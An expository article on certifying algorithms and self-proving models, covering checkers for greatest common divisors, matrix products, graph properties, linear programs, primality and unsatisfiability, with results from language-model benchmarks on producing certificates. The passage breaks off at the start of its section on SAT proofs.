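# Certifying algorithms and checkable certificates as domains for self-proving models

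## What a certificate is and what a self-proving model must do

A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with every answer. The certificate is extra data that a short program, called a checker, can use to confirm that the answer is correct for that input. Anyone who trusts the checker can use the answer without trusting or understanding the program that computed it. The practice is much older than the name. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues note in their long survey, *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), that al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra already described a partial check for multiplications.

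A self-proving model applies this idea to machine learning. It is a learned model, such as a language model, trained to output both an answer and a proof of the answer, which a fixed program then accepts or rejects. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term. The paper opens with the example of a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model may score 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that is an average over many questions and doesn't guarantee that this answer is correct.

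### Input, answer and certificate

Checking an answer requires a specification, an exact statement of what counts as correct. McConnell and colleagues split it into a precondition φ(x), which states what inputs x are legal, and a postcondition ψ(x, y), which states when y is a correct answer for x. A certifying algorithm takes x and returns y together with a certificate w. The link between them is the witness predicate W(x, y, w), a condition that is either true or false of the three together, and the checker is the program that evaluates it. The predicate has to satisfy one implication:

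if φ(x) and W(x, y, w), then ψ(x, y).

Two further requirements are deliberately informal. Checkability means that deciding whether W holds must be trivial. McConnell and colleagues suggest that "trivial" could mean that the checker runs in linear time, that it consists of many small local tests, or that it is simple enough to prove correct formally. Simplicity means that the implication must have an elementary proof, so that a user can see why a valid certificate settles the question.

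Both demands are needed, because each rules out choices of W that the other allows. Suppose w is a complete log of the program's run, and W is the condition that the log is accurate. Checking the log is easy, but showing that an accurate log implies a correct answer amounts to proving the whole program correct, so simplicity fails. If W is instead just the postcondition, the implication is obvious, but evaluating W means solving the original problem, so checkability fails.

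The algorithm's designer needs to know that a certificate always exists, which is often a deep theorem, but the user does not. When a run returns a certificate that passes the check, the user knows that one exists for that input. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) gives machine-checked proofs for several checkers and deliberately leaves existence unproved.

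Some certificates, called existence witnesses, are the object whose existence is in question, such as a path between two points of a network. A certificate showing that no such object exists is called a refutation. Refutations tend to be harder to obtain than existence witnesses.

### The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198

Euclid's algorithm divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder. Here 252 = 1·198 + 54, then 198 = 3·54 + 36, then 54 = 1·36 + 18, and finally 36 = 2·18. The last nonzero remainder, 18, is the greatest common divisor. The extended version of the algorithm also writes each remainder in terms of the two inputs, so 54 = 252 − 198, 36 = 4·198 − 3·252, and 18 = 54 − 36 = 4·252 − 5·198. It returns 18 as the answer and the pair (4, −5), called Bézout coefficients, as the certificate.

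The checker confirms that 18 divides 252 (14 times) and 198 (11 times), and that 4·252 − 5·198 = 1008 − 990 = 18. The divisions show that 18 is a common divisor. The equation shows that it is the greatest, because any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides 4·252 − 5·198, which is 18, and so cannot exceed 18.

A checker that omits either half of the check will accept some wrong answers. The number 36 passes the identity test, since 36 = 8·252 − 10·198, but it does not divide 198. The number 9 divides both inputs, but no integer coefficients yield it because every integer combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. The lemma also requires the answer to be nonnegative, a third condition that is easy to forget. Without that test, a checker would accept −18 with the coefficients −4 and 5.

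If the checker accepts, the answer is correct for any legal input, but if it rejects, the answer may still be right. The correct answer 18 fails with the pair (4, −4), for example, because 1008 − 792 is 216. A correct answer can also have more than one valid certificate. The checker must accept (−7, 9) as well as (4, −5), since −1764 + 1782 is also 18.

### Strongly, ordinarily and weakly certifying algorithms

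What should a certifying algorithm do with an illegal input? McConnell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of algorithm by the answer.

A strongly certifying algorithm halts on every input and proves either that the input was illegal or that the answer is correct, and the certificate shows which. One example colours the points of a planar graph (a network that can be drawn without crossing lines) with five colours so that neighbouring points always differ. Given any graph, it returns either a valid colouring or a proof that the graph is not planar. It does not decide whether a graph is planar, since it also colours some graphs that are not.

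An ordinary certifying algorithm also halts on every input, but its certificate proves only that one of the two alternatives holds. For example, binary search looks for a number z in a sorted list A by repeated halving. If z is absent, the certificate is a position i with A[i] < z < A[i+1]. This proves that z is absent only if the list is sorted, and checking that generally requires reading the whole list, which binary search is meant to avoid.

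A weakly certifying algorithm may not halt on illegal inputs. For example, a program might require a satisfiable logical formula as input and try random assignments until one satisfies it. That assignment certifies the result, but on an unsatisfiable formula the program runs forever. Every deterministic program with a formal correctness proof can be made weakly certifying, though the construction is artificial. Where all inputs are legal, the three kinds of certifying algorithm coincide.

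### Testing, program proofs and the checker itself

Testing a program requires inputs whose correct answers are already known, and it gives little evidence about how the program handles other inputs. A checker can test the program's output on every run, even when nobody knows the correct answer beforehand.

Program verification is stronger than a certificate because it proves once that a program is correct for all inputs, whereas a certificate covers only a single answer. It also takes much more work. For example, the software library LEDA contains a program for finding a maximum matching, which is the largest possible set of edges in a graph with no two sharing an endpoint. The program has 330 lines, and its description and correctness proof run to over 20 pages. In *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow recall that the LEDA group considered verifying the program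 but gave up after estimating that it would take several person-years, while verification of the checker succeeded. Only about a decade later did Abdulaziz largely complete a machine-checked proof of the underlying algorithm.

The checker must also be correct, and even a short program can contain a gap. LEDA's matching checker has 26 lines, and its developers had long considered it evidently correct. The verification effort showed that it never tested whether the edges of the proposed matching belong to the graph, so a list of invented edges of the right length could pass. LEDA's own matching program was unlikely to produce such a list, but a prover (whatever produces the answer and certificate) that searches for anything the checker will accept is more likely to find one.

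The checker, the hardware it runs on and the specification form the trusted base, all of which must be correct for an acceptance to be reliable. A specification can be incomplete, as when a sorting checker confirms only that the output is in ascending order and so accepts a list of zeros for any input. The checker must also confirm that the output contains the same elements as the input, and McConnell and colleagues add that it must use an input that the program being checked could not alter.

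### Checking without a certificate

Some checks need no certificate. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) develops a theory of result checkers, which take an existing program P unmodified and may call it again on other inputs. The checker accepts with high probability if P is correct on all inputs, and rejects with high probability if P is wrong on the input at hand. If P is right on this input but wrong on some other, the checker may accept or reject.

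Follow-up work used the same trick to correct a faulty program's answers. Suppose a program adds correctly for most pairs of numbers but not all. To add x and y, we pick a random r, have the program compute x + r and y − r, and then have it add the two results. This replaces one fixed addition, which the program may get wrong, with three random ones, each of which it probably gets right. With a certifying algorithm, by contrast, the program itself must supply the evidence for its answer. McConnell and colleagues also require the checker to be simple, whereas Blum and Kannan allow any efficient program.

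The best-known check without a certificate is Rūsiņš Freivalds' 1977 test, which decides whether AB = C for three n×n matrices without multiplying A by B. For matrices with entries 0 and 1 and arithmetic modulo 2, the test chooses a random vector r of n bits, computes Br, A(Br) and Cr, and accepts if A(Br) = Cr. This takes three matrix-vector products, or about n² steps. By comparison, the fastest known matrix multiplication took about n^2.81 steps in 1977 and about n^2.373 by the time of *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016).

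A correct product always passes. If C is wrong, the matrix X = AB − C has a row with a 1 in some position k. Once the other bits of r are fixed, exactly one of the two values of the k-th bit makes that row's product with r equal to 1, in which case Xr is not zero and the test rejects. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2. The bound is tight, because if C has a single wrong entry, in column k, the test catches the error exactly when the k-th bit of r is 1. Repeating the test t times with fresh random vectors lowers this bound to 2^−t, which is less than one in a million for twenty repetitions.

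The randomness must stay hidden until C is fixed, since a prover that knew r in advance could build a wrong matrix that passes. Whether a deterministic test can match the randomized test's speed is an open problem. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) treats even using fewer than n random bits as a worthwhile goal. The hard case for a deterministic test is a product with many errors that cancel each other out. For integer products with between 1 and n wrong entries, Künnemann's *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) gave a deterministic method that distinguishes them from correct products in nearly n² time.

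McConnell and colleagues give a short argument that, without a certificate, checking the answer to a yes/no question can't be faster than computing it. If a checker could confirm a bare "yes" or "no" faster than any program could compute it, a program could run the checker on both answers and return the one it accepts. That program would compute the answer faster than any program can, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't apply to matrix products, because there are far too many possible products to try. For a question with few possible answers, any saving has to come from the certificate.

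### The definition of a self-proving model

Freivalds' test has most of the features that Amit and colleagues require: a fixed program, random choices and a small probability of error. Their definition adds interaction with a prover. The verifier V is a randomised program that receives an input x and a proposed answer y, sends the prover a series of queries, reads the replies and then accepts or rejects. This is an interactive proof, and a checker is the case in which V sends no queries. People write V by hand for one task; it is not learned. The basic definition assumes that each input x has exactly one correct answer, F*(x), and a more general version allows several correct answers or approximate ones.

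V must be complete and sound. It is complete if there is an honest prover that, for every x, makes V accept the correct answer F*(x) with probability 1. It is sound with soundness error s if, for every x and every wrong answer y, no prover can make V accept y with probability greater than s, even with unlimited computing power and a copy of V's code. The Bézout check has s = 0, and Freivalds' test with t repetitions has s = 2^−t.

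A model's Verifiability is the probability that the verifier V accepts when the input is drawn from a probability distribution μ and the model supplies both the answer and the replies to V. The model is β-self-proving if its Verifiability is at least β. Such a model will usually not be a certifying algorithm, which must produce a valid certificate for every legal input.

High Verifiability implies high accuracy. When V accepts, either the answer is correct or V has mistakenly accepted a wrong one. The first case has probability at most Pr(correct) and the second at most s, so β ≤ Pr(correct) + s, or Pr(correct) ≥ β − s. With β = 0.9 and s = 0.001, the model is right on at least 89.9% of inputs drawn from μ. One can estimate β by running V on fresh inputs, without knowing the correct answers. High accuracy does not imply high Verifiability, since a model can give a correct answer with a proof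 that V rejects.

Soundness is a worst-case guarantee, while Verifiability is an average. The verifier is a fixed, human-written algorithm, so a mathematician can prove a theorem about its behaviour on all inputs against all provers. The model learns from a sample of inputs, and there is no comparable theorem about its behaviour on inputs unlike those it has seen. If users start to ask different questions, Verifiability may fall to zero while s stays the same. Users then receive fewer accepted answers, but a wrong answer is no more likely to pass than before.

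The value s bounds the chance that V accepts a given wrong answer, not the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. Suppose a model multiplies matrices correctly only 1% of the time and a single run of Freivalds' test checks its output. In the worst case, half of the wrong products pass, and about 98% of accepted products are wrong. With twenty repetitions, at most about one accepted product in ten thousand is wrong. Retries also increase the risk. If a user samples new answers until V accepts one, the chance of ending with a wrong answer is at most s times the number of attempts. Deterministic checkers with s = 0 avoid both problems, which is a good reason to prefer them where they exist.

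### NP and coNP

Complexity theory classifies yes/no questions partly by which answers have short certificates. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and theorists roughly equate this with "efficient". NP is the class of yes/no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a checker can confirm in polynomial time, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate.

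The satisfiability problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. It belongs to NP because a satisfying assignment is a witness that anyone can check by substitution. Certifying that a formula is unsatisfiable requires a refutation, and no known kind of refutation is short for every unsatisfiable formula. Whether NP and coNP are the same class is an open problem.

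McConnell and his coauthors prove that if both answers to a yes/no question always have short, quickly checkable certificates, the question is in both NP and coNP. Several colleagues suggested that they limit certifying algorithms to such questions. They declined because certification has also worked for optimal solutions to problems that are probably not in both classes, where certificates can be very long in the worst case but still manageable in practice. Interactive proofs also extend further, to every yes/no question that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory.

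Every yes-instance of a problem in NP has a short certificate, which may be easy or hard to find. The Bézout check is an NP-type proof, as Amit and colleagues point out, and the extended Euclidean algorithm finds the coefficients quickly. By contrast, no known algorithm finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula in polynomial time.

### Four separate costs

Even when a certificate is easy to check, the other steps can take a lot of computation, so it helps to consider four steps separately: finding the answer, finding the certificate, writing the certificate out and checking it.

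The greatest common divisor takes little work by all four measures. Euclid's algorithm finds the answer, and its extended version finds the coefficients with a little more arithmetic at each division. The coefficients are no longer than the inputs, and checking takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions with remainder. Producing the proof can still be harder for a learned model than producing the answer. One small model that Amit and colleagues trained gave the right divisor for 98.8% of inputs but a valid proof for only 60.3%.

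In other problems, conventional algorithms can also need more time to produce a certificate than an answer alone. McConnell and colleagues report that the best known algorithms for maximum matching produce certificates anyway, and that checking them takes almost no time by comparison. For testing whether a graph is planar, certification multiplied the running time by a factor between 2 and 10. For testing whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two points, the fastest algorithms took time proportional to the size of the graph, while the best certifying algorithm known in 2010 took time proportional to the square of the number of points. They still recommend the certifying algorithm for small graphs and for generating test cases for the faster one.

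Certificate length matters more for a language model than for an ordinary program, because the model generates its output one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time and can handle only a limited number of tokens. A certificate of several gigabytes may be routine for a solver that writes to disk but impossible for a model to write unaided.

Finally, checking must take less computation than the honest prover's work. Otherwise, as Amit and colleagues observe, the verifier could run the honest prover and compute the answer itself.

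## Short certificates in graph problems, linear programming and primality

Some yes/no questions have a short certificate for either answer. The certificate for "yes" is usually the object in question, such as a colouring. The certificate for "no" must be another object that exists exactly when the first one doesn't, and identifying it takes a theorem. Jack Edmonds, who drew attention to such theorems in the 1960s, called them good characterizations. When a problem has a good characterization, a self-proving model can support whichever answer is right, and the checker can be deterministic, with a soundness error of zero.

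### Two-colourings and odd cycles

A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be coloured with two colours so that every edge joins vertices of different colours. Such a colouring certifies that the graph is bipartite, and a cycle with an odd number of edges certifies that it is not, because the colours have to alternate around a cycle. In the 5-cycle (five vertices in a ring), the colours run red, green, red, green, red, and the last edge then joins two red vertices.

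The standard algorithm needs only a small change to produce these certificates. In a connected graph, it colours one vertex red, then repeatedly gives each uncoloured neighbour of a coloured vertex the opposite colour, recording which neighbour determined each new colour. It then checks every edge. If an edge joins two vertices of the same colour, the algorithm follows the recorded neighbours back from both vertices until the two paths meet. The path lengths are both even or both odd, so their sum is even, and adding the edge gives a cycle of odd length.

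A program checks a colouring by reading each edge once. It checks an odd cycle by confirming that consecutive vertices are neighbours, that the last vertex connects to the first, and that the number of edges is odd.

### Planar graphs and the LEDA bug

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began LEDA, a library of graph and geometry programs, in the late 1980s. In 1991 its developers added a fast planarity test based on a well-known algorithm by John Hopcroft and Robert Tarjan. They had tried the test on a small number of graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. Mehlhorn and Näher took some days to find the bug, which was in the implementation, since the algorithm itself was correct.

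The program already returned an embedding whenever it answered "planar", so users could check that answer. It returned nothing to support "non-planar", the answer it got wrong. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that programs should return evidence for their answers that users can easily check, and they made this a design principle for the whole library.

By Kuratowski's theorem, every non-planar graph contains a subdivision of K₅ or K₃,₃, which can serve as a certificate that the graph is not planar. K₅ has five vertices, all joined to each other, and in K₃,₃ each of three vertices is joined to each of three others. A subdivision is a copy in which paths may replace single edges. To trust the certificate, the user needs only the easier converse, that a graph containing such a subdivision cannot be planar.

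The converse follows from Euler's formula. If a connected graph with n vertices and m edges can be drawn without crossings, and the drawing has f faces (regions, including the outer one), then n + f = m + 2. K₅ has 5 vertices and 10 edges, so it would need 7 faces. Each face has at least three edges around it and each edge borders at most two faces, so there can be at most 6 faces (20/3, rounded down). K₃,₃ has 6 vertices and 9 edges, so it would need 5 faces. It has no odd cycles, so each face has at least four edges around it, and there can be at most 4 faces (18/4, rounded down).

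Fast algorithms for finding a Kuratowski subgraph existed in 1993, but Mehlhorn and Näher found them too complicated to implement. They instead used a simple loop that goes through the edges and deletes each one whose removal leaves the graph non-planar. The remaining graph is minimally non-planar, so by Kuratowski's theorem it is a subdivision of K₅ or K₃,₃. The loop runs the planarity test once per edge, so its running time is quadratic in the graph's size. In 1997 Hundack, Mehlhorn and Näher published a linear-time method.

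The loop is safe even if its planarity test has a bug. If the test wrongly declares a planar graph non-planar, any subgraph the loop returns is still planar, so it contains no copy of K₅ or K₃,₃ and the checker rejects it.

To certify that a graph is planar, LEDA uses a combinatorial embedding, which lists each vertex's neighbours in counterclockwise order. A drawing would also certify planarity, but checking it for crossings in linear time is not simple. LEDA's checker walks along the edges of the embedding, and when it arrives at v from u, it leaves for the neighbour after u in v's list. It continues until it is back at its first step. Each such closed walk traces the boundary of one face. The checker counts the walks and accepts a connected graph if the count satisfies Euler's formula.

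For example, take a triangle b, c, d with an extra vertex a attached to b and an extra vertex e attached to d. The lists are a: (b), b: (a, c, d), c: (d, b), d: (b, c, e) and e: (d). They produce one walk of seven steps and one of three, so f = 2, and the equation holds because 5 vertices + 2 walks = 5 edges + 2. For a non-planar graph, every choice of lists produces too few walks.

### Maximum matchings and odd-set covers

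A program that finds a maximum matching has to show that no larger one exists. Edmonds' 1965 theorem does this with a labelling of the vertices, called an odd-set cover. Each vertex gets a nonnegative integer, and every edge must either have an endpoint labelled 1 or join two vertices with the same label, which must be 2 or higher. If nᵢ is the number of vertices labelled i, then no matching can have more edges than

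n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The proof is a short count. Each vertex labelled 1 can belong to only one edge of a matching. Every other edge of the matching uses up two vertices with the same label i ≥ 2, so at most ⌊nᵢ/2⌋ edges can have that label at both ends.

In the 5-cycle, two edges that share no vertex form a matching and leave one vertex unmatched. To show that no matching is larger, give all five vertices the label 2. Every edge then joins two vertices labelled 2, so a matching can have at most ⌊5/2⌋ = 2 edges.

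If the only labels were 0 and 1, the certificate would be a vertex cover, a set of vertices that includes an endpoint of every edge. The smallest vertex cover of the 5-cycle has three vertices, so it would not rule out a matching of three edges. In bipartite graphs, a smallest vertex cover is always enough to prove that a largest matching is optimal, because by a theorem of Dénes Kőnig the two have the same size. For general graphs, the hard part of Edmonds' work is proving that some odd-set cover always gives a bound equal to the size of the largest matching. His algorithm finds such a cover along with the matching.

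### What language models have produced for graphs

All these certificates are about as long as a description of the graph. The table gives the most a model would have to write for a graph with n ≥ 3 vertices.

| Question | Certificate for "yes" | Certificate for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the graph bipartite? | n colours | a cycle of at most n vertices |
| Is it planar? | neighbour lists with at most 6n − 12 entries | a subgraph of at most n + 5 edges |
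| Is there a matching of k edges? | k edges | n labels |

Most tests of language models on graphs grade only the answer. *GTA* (2026) includes a bipartiteness test on graphs of 15 to 40 vertices, and accuracy on sparse graphs ranged from 75.9% to 89.9% depending on how the prompt described the graph. A model can guess the answer to a yes/no question, so these figures don't measure how often it could have produced the odd cycle that proves a graph is not bipartite. In *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025), a method in which the model writes a program to find the answer averaged 99.9% on simple graph questions, against 90.2% for the best earlier text-based method.

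Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, come closest to testing the certificates themselves. Their benchmark, Merlin-Bench, gives a model ten minutes per case, and in the problems described here the model may submit one certificate, which a deterministic program checks. One experiment used 18 cases from three problems that have efficient algorithms:

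- **Maximum flow.** The task is to send as much as possible from a source to a sink through edges of limited capacity. The certificate is the flow on every edge, together with a cut, a set of vertices that contains the source but not the sink. The capacity leaving the cut must equal the flow.
- **Minimum vertex cover in a bipartite graph.** The certificate is a cover and a matching of the same size.
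- **2-SAT.** This is satisfiability for formulas whose clauses each have two parts. The certificate is a satisfying assignment, or else two chains of implications, one from some variable x to "not x" and one back again.

Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, could write and run code. Luna and Terra each passed 17 of the 18 cases and Sol passed all of them.

These scores are weaker evidence of the models' ability to find refutations than they seem. In all six flow cases the source vertex alone is a minimum cut, and in the vertex-cover cases one whole side of the graph is a minimum cover, so finding that half of the certificate takes no searching. Only the two unsatisfiable 2-SAT formulas required refutations that weren't obvious, and all three models found both.

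Shu and colleagues also tested Terra and Sol without tools. On the six flow problems, Terra's passes fell from five to one and Sol's from six to one. The problem each still solved was small. The other five networks have between 5,000 and 24,704 edges, and the certificate must state the flow on every edge, so a model without tools had to write thousands of numbers in ten minutes. The models could therefore have failed because they couldn't find a certificate or because they couldn't write one that long. A test with small graphs would help distinguish these explanations, but published tests that ask for an odd cycle or a Kuratowski subgraph are hard to find.

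### Linear programming and weak duality

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. For example:

maximise 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 6, x ≤ 3 and x, y ≥ 0.

The point (3, 1) satisfies all the constraints and gives 3·3 + 2·1 = 11. Multiplying the constraints by 2, 0 and 1 and adding them gives 2(x + y) + x = 3x + 2y on the left and 8 + 0 + 3 = 11 on the right. Every permitted point therefore satisfies 3x + 2y ≤ 11, so (3, 1) is optimal. The certificate is the list of multipliers (2, 0, 1).

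In general, a program in this form maximises cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one constraint. A valid list of multipliers λ has no negative entries and satisfies Aᵀλ ≥ c, which means that the combined constraint has coefficients at least as large as those of the objective. Then

cᵀx ≤ (Aᵀλ)ᵀx = λᵀ(Ax) ≤ λᵀb.

The first inequality holds because x has no negative entries, and the last because λ has none. Every valid λ therefore gives an upper bound λᵀb on the optimum, a result called weak duality. Finding the λ that gives the lowest bound is another linear program, called the dual.

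Strong duality is the deeper theorem that, if both programs have feasible solutions, the best bound equals the optimum. Every optimal solution therefore has multipliers that prove it optimal. The max-flow min-cut theorem and Kőnig's theorem are special cases. *A²utoLPBench* (2026) uses strong duality in reverse to generate test problems, constructing a program around a chosen solution and its multipliers.

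Like Bézout coefficients, the multipliers need not be unique. In the example, (0, 2/3, 7/3) also works because it reproduces 3x + 2y and gives the bound 4 + 7 = 11.

### Infeasible and unbounded programs

Farkas' lemma provides a certificate that a linear program has no feasible solution. The system Ax ≤ b, x ≥ 0 has no solution exactly when there are nonnegative multipliers λ with Aᵀλ ≥ 0 and λᵀb < 0. These multipliers are the certificate, because any solution x would have to satisfy 0 ≤ λᵀAx ≤ λᵀb < 0, which is impossible.

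Suppose we add x + 2y ≥ 6 to the example, written as −x − 2y ≤ −6. If we add the first two constraints and twice the new one, the left side is (x + y) + (x + 3y) − 2x − 4y = 0 and the right side is 4 + 6 − 12 = −2. The constraints therefore imply 0 ≤ −2, so no point can satisfy them all.

The remaining possibility is an unbounded program, in which the objective can increase without limit. The certificate is a feasible point and a direction in which one can move from that point indefinitely, increasing the objective without violating any constraint.

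Commercial software has got such cases wrong. McConnell and colleagues give an example in which Mathematica 4.2 was given the constraints x = 1 and x = 2. It returned 2 when asked for the smallest x, and reported that the problem was unbounded when asked for the largest. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0 = 1, which proves that no x satisfies both.

A certificate of optimality contains one number per variable and one per constraint, and a checker needs little more than two multiplications by the matrix A. But an exact solution to a problem with n constraints may involve fractions with roughly n times as many digits as the input. Most solvers use rounded arithmetic, so their multipliers may narrowly fail an exact check. *ModelEquivBench* (2026), which compares optimisation models written by language models with reference versions, uses one program to search for multipliers and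 a separate verifier to recompute every identity and inequality in exact fractions, without relying on what the solver reported.

*Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) formalises the theory behind these certificates, including Farkas' lemma and duality. Its proofs are written in Lean, where a small program checks every step. Trusting an accepted certificate requires only weak duality and the easy half of Farkas' lemma. If the variables must be whole numbers, strong duality can fail, and multipliers of this kind may no longer prove optimality.

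### Language models and dual solutions

*DualSchool* (Klamkin, Deza and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can write the dual of a linear program, a step that comes before the certificate. The test used more than 1,300 small programs, averaging about three to six constraints in each dataset. Most of the models could recite the procedure but couldn't carry it out reliably. The best score on any dataset was 47.8%, by Phi 4, a model with 14 billion parameters. On a set of two-variable problems, the same model got 1% right, or 14% with a worked example in the prompt. When asked whether a given dual was correct, most models scored at or below chance.

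All of these were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and they are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Klamkin and colleagues also ran into a more lasting problem with grading. The dual has the same optimal value as the original program, so a model that copies out the original passes any test that compares optimal values. They had to compare the structure of the two programs instead. Multipliers are easier to grade because a checker can test them directly against the original constraints, and copying the original program does not help a model pass.

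In Guo and Bereyhi (2026), *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, models wrote numerical solutions directly. One task was to divide a power budget among radio channels so as to send the most data. The models often exploited the structure of the problem, but they became less reliable as the number of variables grew. Telling them which constraint they had violated helped considerably. A single multiplier on the total budget would be enough to certify the optimum in the power problem, but the models were asked only for the solution, which was compared with a conventional solver's. We still don't know whether current models can write correct multipliers without a solver, though this would be easy to test.

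### Pratt's certificate for prime numbers

A factor shows that a number is composite, but factors can be very hard to find. Fermat's little theorem gives an easier certificate. If n is prime and doesn't divide a, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by n, written aⁿ⁻¹ ≡ 1 (mod n). For n = 15 and a = 2 the remainder is 4, which proves that 15 is composite without revealing a factor. Some composite numbers pass this test for most choices of a, but in a refinement by Gary Miller and Michael Rabin, at least three quarters of the possible bases for any odd composite number prove it composite.

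In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that primes have short certificates too. A certificate for p consists of a base g, the prime factorisation of p − 1, and a certificate of the same kind for each prime factor. The checker confirms that the factors multiply to p − 1, that gᵖ⁻¹ ≡ 1 (mod p), and that g^((p−1)/q) is not 1 modulo p for any prime factor q of p − 1.

For p = 97 the base is 5 and the factorisation is 96 = 2⁵·3. Repeated squaring gives the powers quickly:

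- 5² ≡ 25, 5⁴ ≡ 43, 5⁸ ≡ 6, 5¹⁶ ≡ 36 and 5³² ≡ 35
- 5⁴⁸ = 5³²·5¹⁶ ≡ 35·36 ≡ 96
- 5⁹⁶ ≡ 96² ≡ 1

The factor 2 requires 5⁴⁸ to differ from 1, and the factor 3 requires the same of 5³². Both do.

The order of 5 modulo 97 is the smallest positive exponent at which its power is 1 modulo 97. The order divides 96 because 5⁹⁶ ≡ 1. Any proper divisor of 96 also divides 48 or 32, and neither 5⁴⁸ nor 5³² is 1 modulo 97, so the order is exactly 96. The powers of 5 therefore include all 96 nonzero remainders. Each power of 5 has an inverse modulo 97, but a factor of 97 between 1 and 97 would not, so 97 is prime. *An Intuitionistic Glance at Primes* (2025) sets out this argument for the general case.

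The certificates for the smaller primes are necessary. Suppose a prover claims that 15 is prime, gives 4 as the base and lists 14 as a prime. Then 4¹⁴ ≡ 1 (mod 15), and 4^(14/14) = 4 is not 1, so the claim passes every test on the powers. The verifier catches the error only by requiring a certificate for 14.

The whole collection of certificates is short. Let f(p) be the number of odd primes in it, counting repeats. Each odd prime factor q of p − 1 has its own collection, so f(p) is 1 plus the sum of f(q) over those factors. If each f(q) is at most log₂ q, the sum is at most log₂((p − 1)/2), because p − 1 is even and the product of its odd prime factors is at most (p − 1)/2. Adding 1 gives f(p) ≤ log₂(p − 1). A 64-bit prime therefore needs at most 64 entries, each with a base and a factorisation.

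The checker computes the powers, so the model would not have to write them out. Suitable bases are often common enough to find by guessing. For 97, for example, 32 of the 96 nonzero remainders work. The obstacle is factoring p − 1, because no efficient method is known for factoring large numbers in general. The 250-digit number RSA-250, factored in 2020, took about 2,700 years of processor time. A prime with a thousand digits has a Pratt certificate that fits on a few hundred pages at most, but there may be no practical way to find it. Language model benchmarks don't seem to include producing primality certificates yet.

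### Elliptic-curve certificates

Pratt's method depends on a single number, p − 1. In 1986 Shafi Goldwasser and Joe Kilian replaced p − 1 with a number that the prover can choose from many, and Oliver Atkin and François Morain later made the approach practical.

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of y² = x³ + ax + b, together with one extra point. Two points on the curve can be added to get a third, and the extra point acts as zero in this addition. By Hasse's theorem, a curve modulo a prime r has at most (√r + 1)² points. A certificate that N is prime contains a curve, a point P on it other than zero, and a prime q larger than (N^(1/4) + 1)². The checker works modulo N and confirms that adding q copies of P gives zero. It also confirms that 4a³ + 27b² has no common factor with N, so that the curve remains valid modulo every prime factor of N.

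If N were composite, it would have a prime factor r no larger than √N, and modulo r the curve would have at most (N^(1/4) + 1)² points, which is fewer than q. But adding q copies of P also gives zero modulo r, and q is prime, so the multiples of P would include q different points. That is impossible, so N is prime provided q is. The certificate continues with a curve for q, then for the next prime, until the numbers are small enough to check directly.

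The prover looks for an elliptic curve whose number of points is a small factor times a probable prime. If the number of points on one curve is too hard to factor, the prover can try another curve, an option Pratt's method lacks. As with Pratt's method, the certificate's length grows roughly with the square of the number of digits in the prime.

In 2023 Andreas Enge used this method to certify that a number consisting of 86,453 ones is prime, which was then the record. Much larger primes are known, but they have special forms that make the proof easier. For example, the prime 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1, found in 2024, has more than 41 million digits. Its proof is easier because adding 1 to it gives a power of 2, whose factorisation is already known.

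### Certificates after polynomial-time primality testing

In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published an algorithm that decides primality in polynomial time without randomness. A checker can therefore decide primality without a certificate or a prover, but the running time of the best proven versions grows with about the sixth power of the number of digits. The time needed to check an elliptic-curve certificate grows with roughly the third power.

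For everyday purposes, the Miller–Rabin test is a stronger competitor. Each random base fails to detect a composite number with probability at most 1/4, so 20 bases leave an error below one in a trillion, and the test is fast. Primality is therefore a poor showcase for self-proving models, because a user who can tolerate a tiny chance of error gains almost nothing from the proof.

Formal proofs allow no chance of error, and certificates can make them much faster to check. *The set of primes is supernatural* (2026) includes Lean proofs that certain large numbers are prime, one of them slightly above 2⁶⁴. Lean originally checked the largest by trial division, which took about 2³¹ steps for a single number and added about an hour each time the project was compiled. Pratt-style certificates replaced these proofs, with the factorisation of p − 1 and a base written into the file for each prime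 p.

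## Proofs that a formula is unsatisfiable

For graphs, linear programs and primes, the size of a certificate is at most polynomial in the size of the input. Nobody knows how to guarantee this for proofs that a formula is unsatisfiable, and one such proof took up two petabytes. Even so, these proofs are routine. Engineers use SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a formula is satisfiable, to help check hardware and software, and all the leading solvers can write a proof when they report that a formula is unsatisfiable.

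### Clauses, unit propagation and solvers

SAT solvers read formulas in clause form. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a list of literals of which at least one must be true. The formula is a set of clauses that must all hold together. For example:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Each of the four possible assignments makes one of these clauses false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Trying every assignment is easy with two variables, but a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments.

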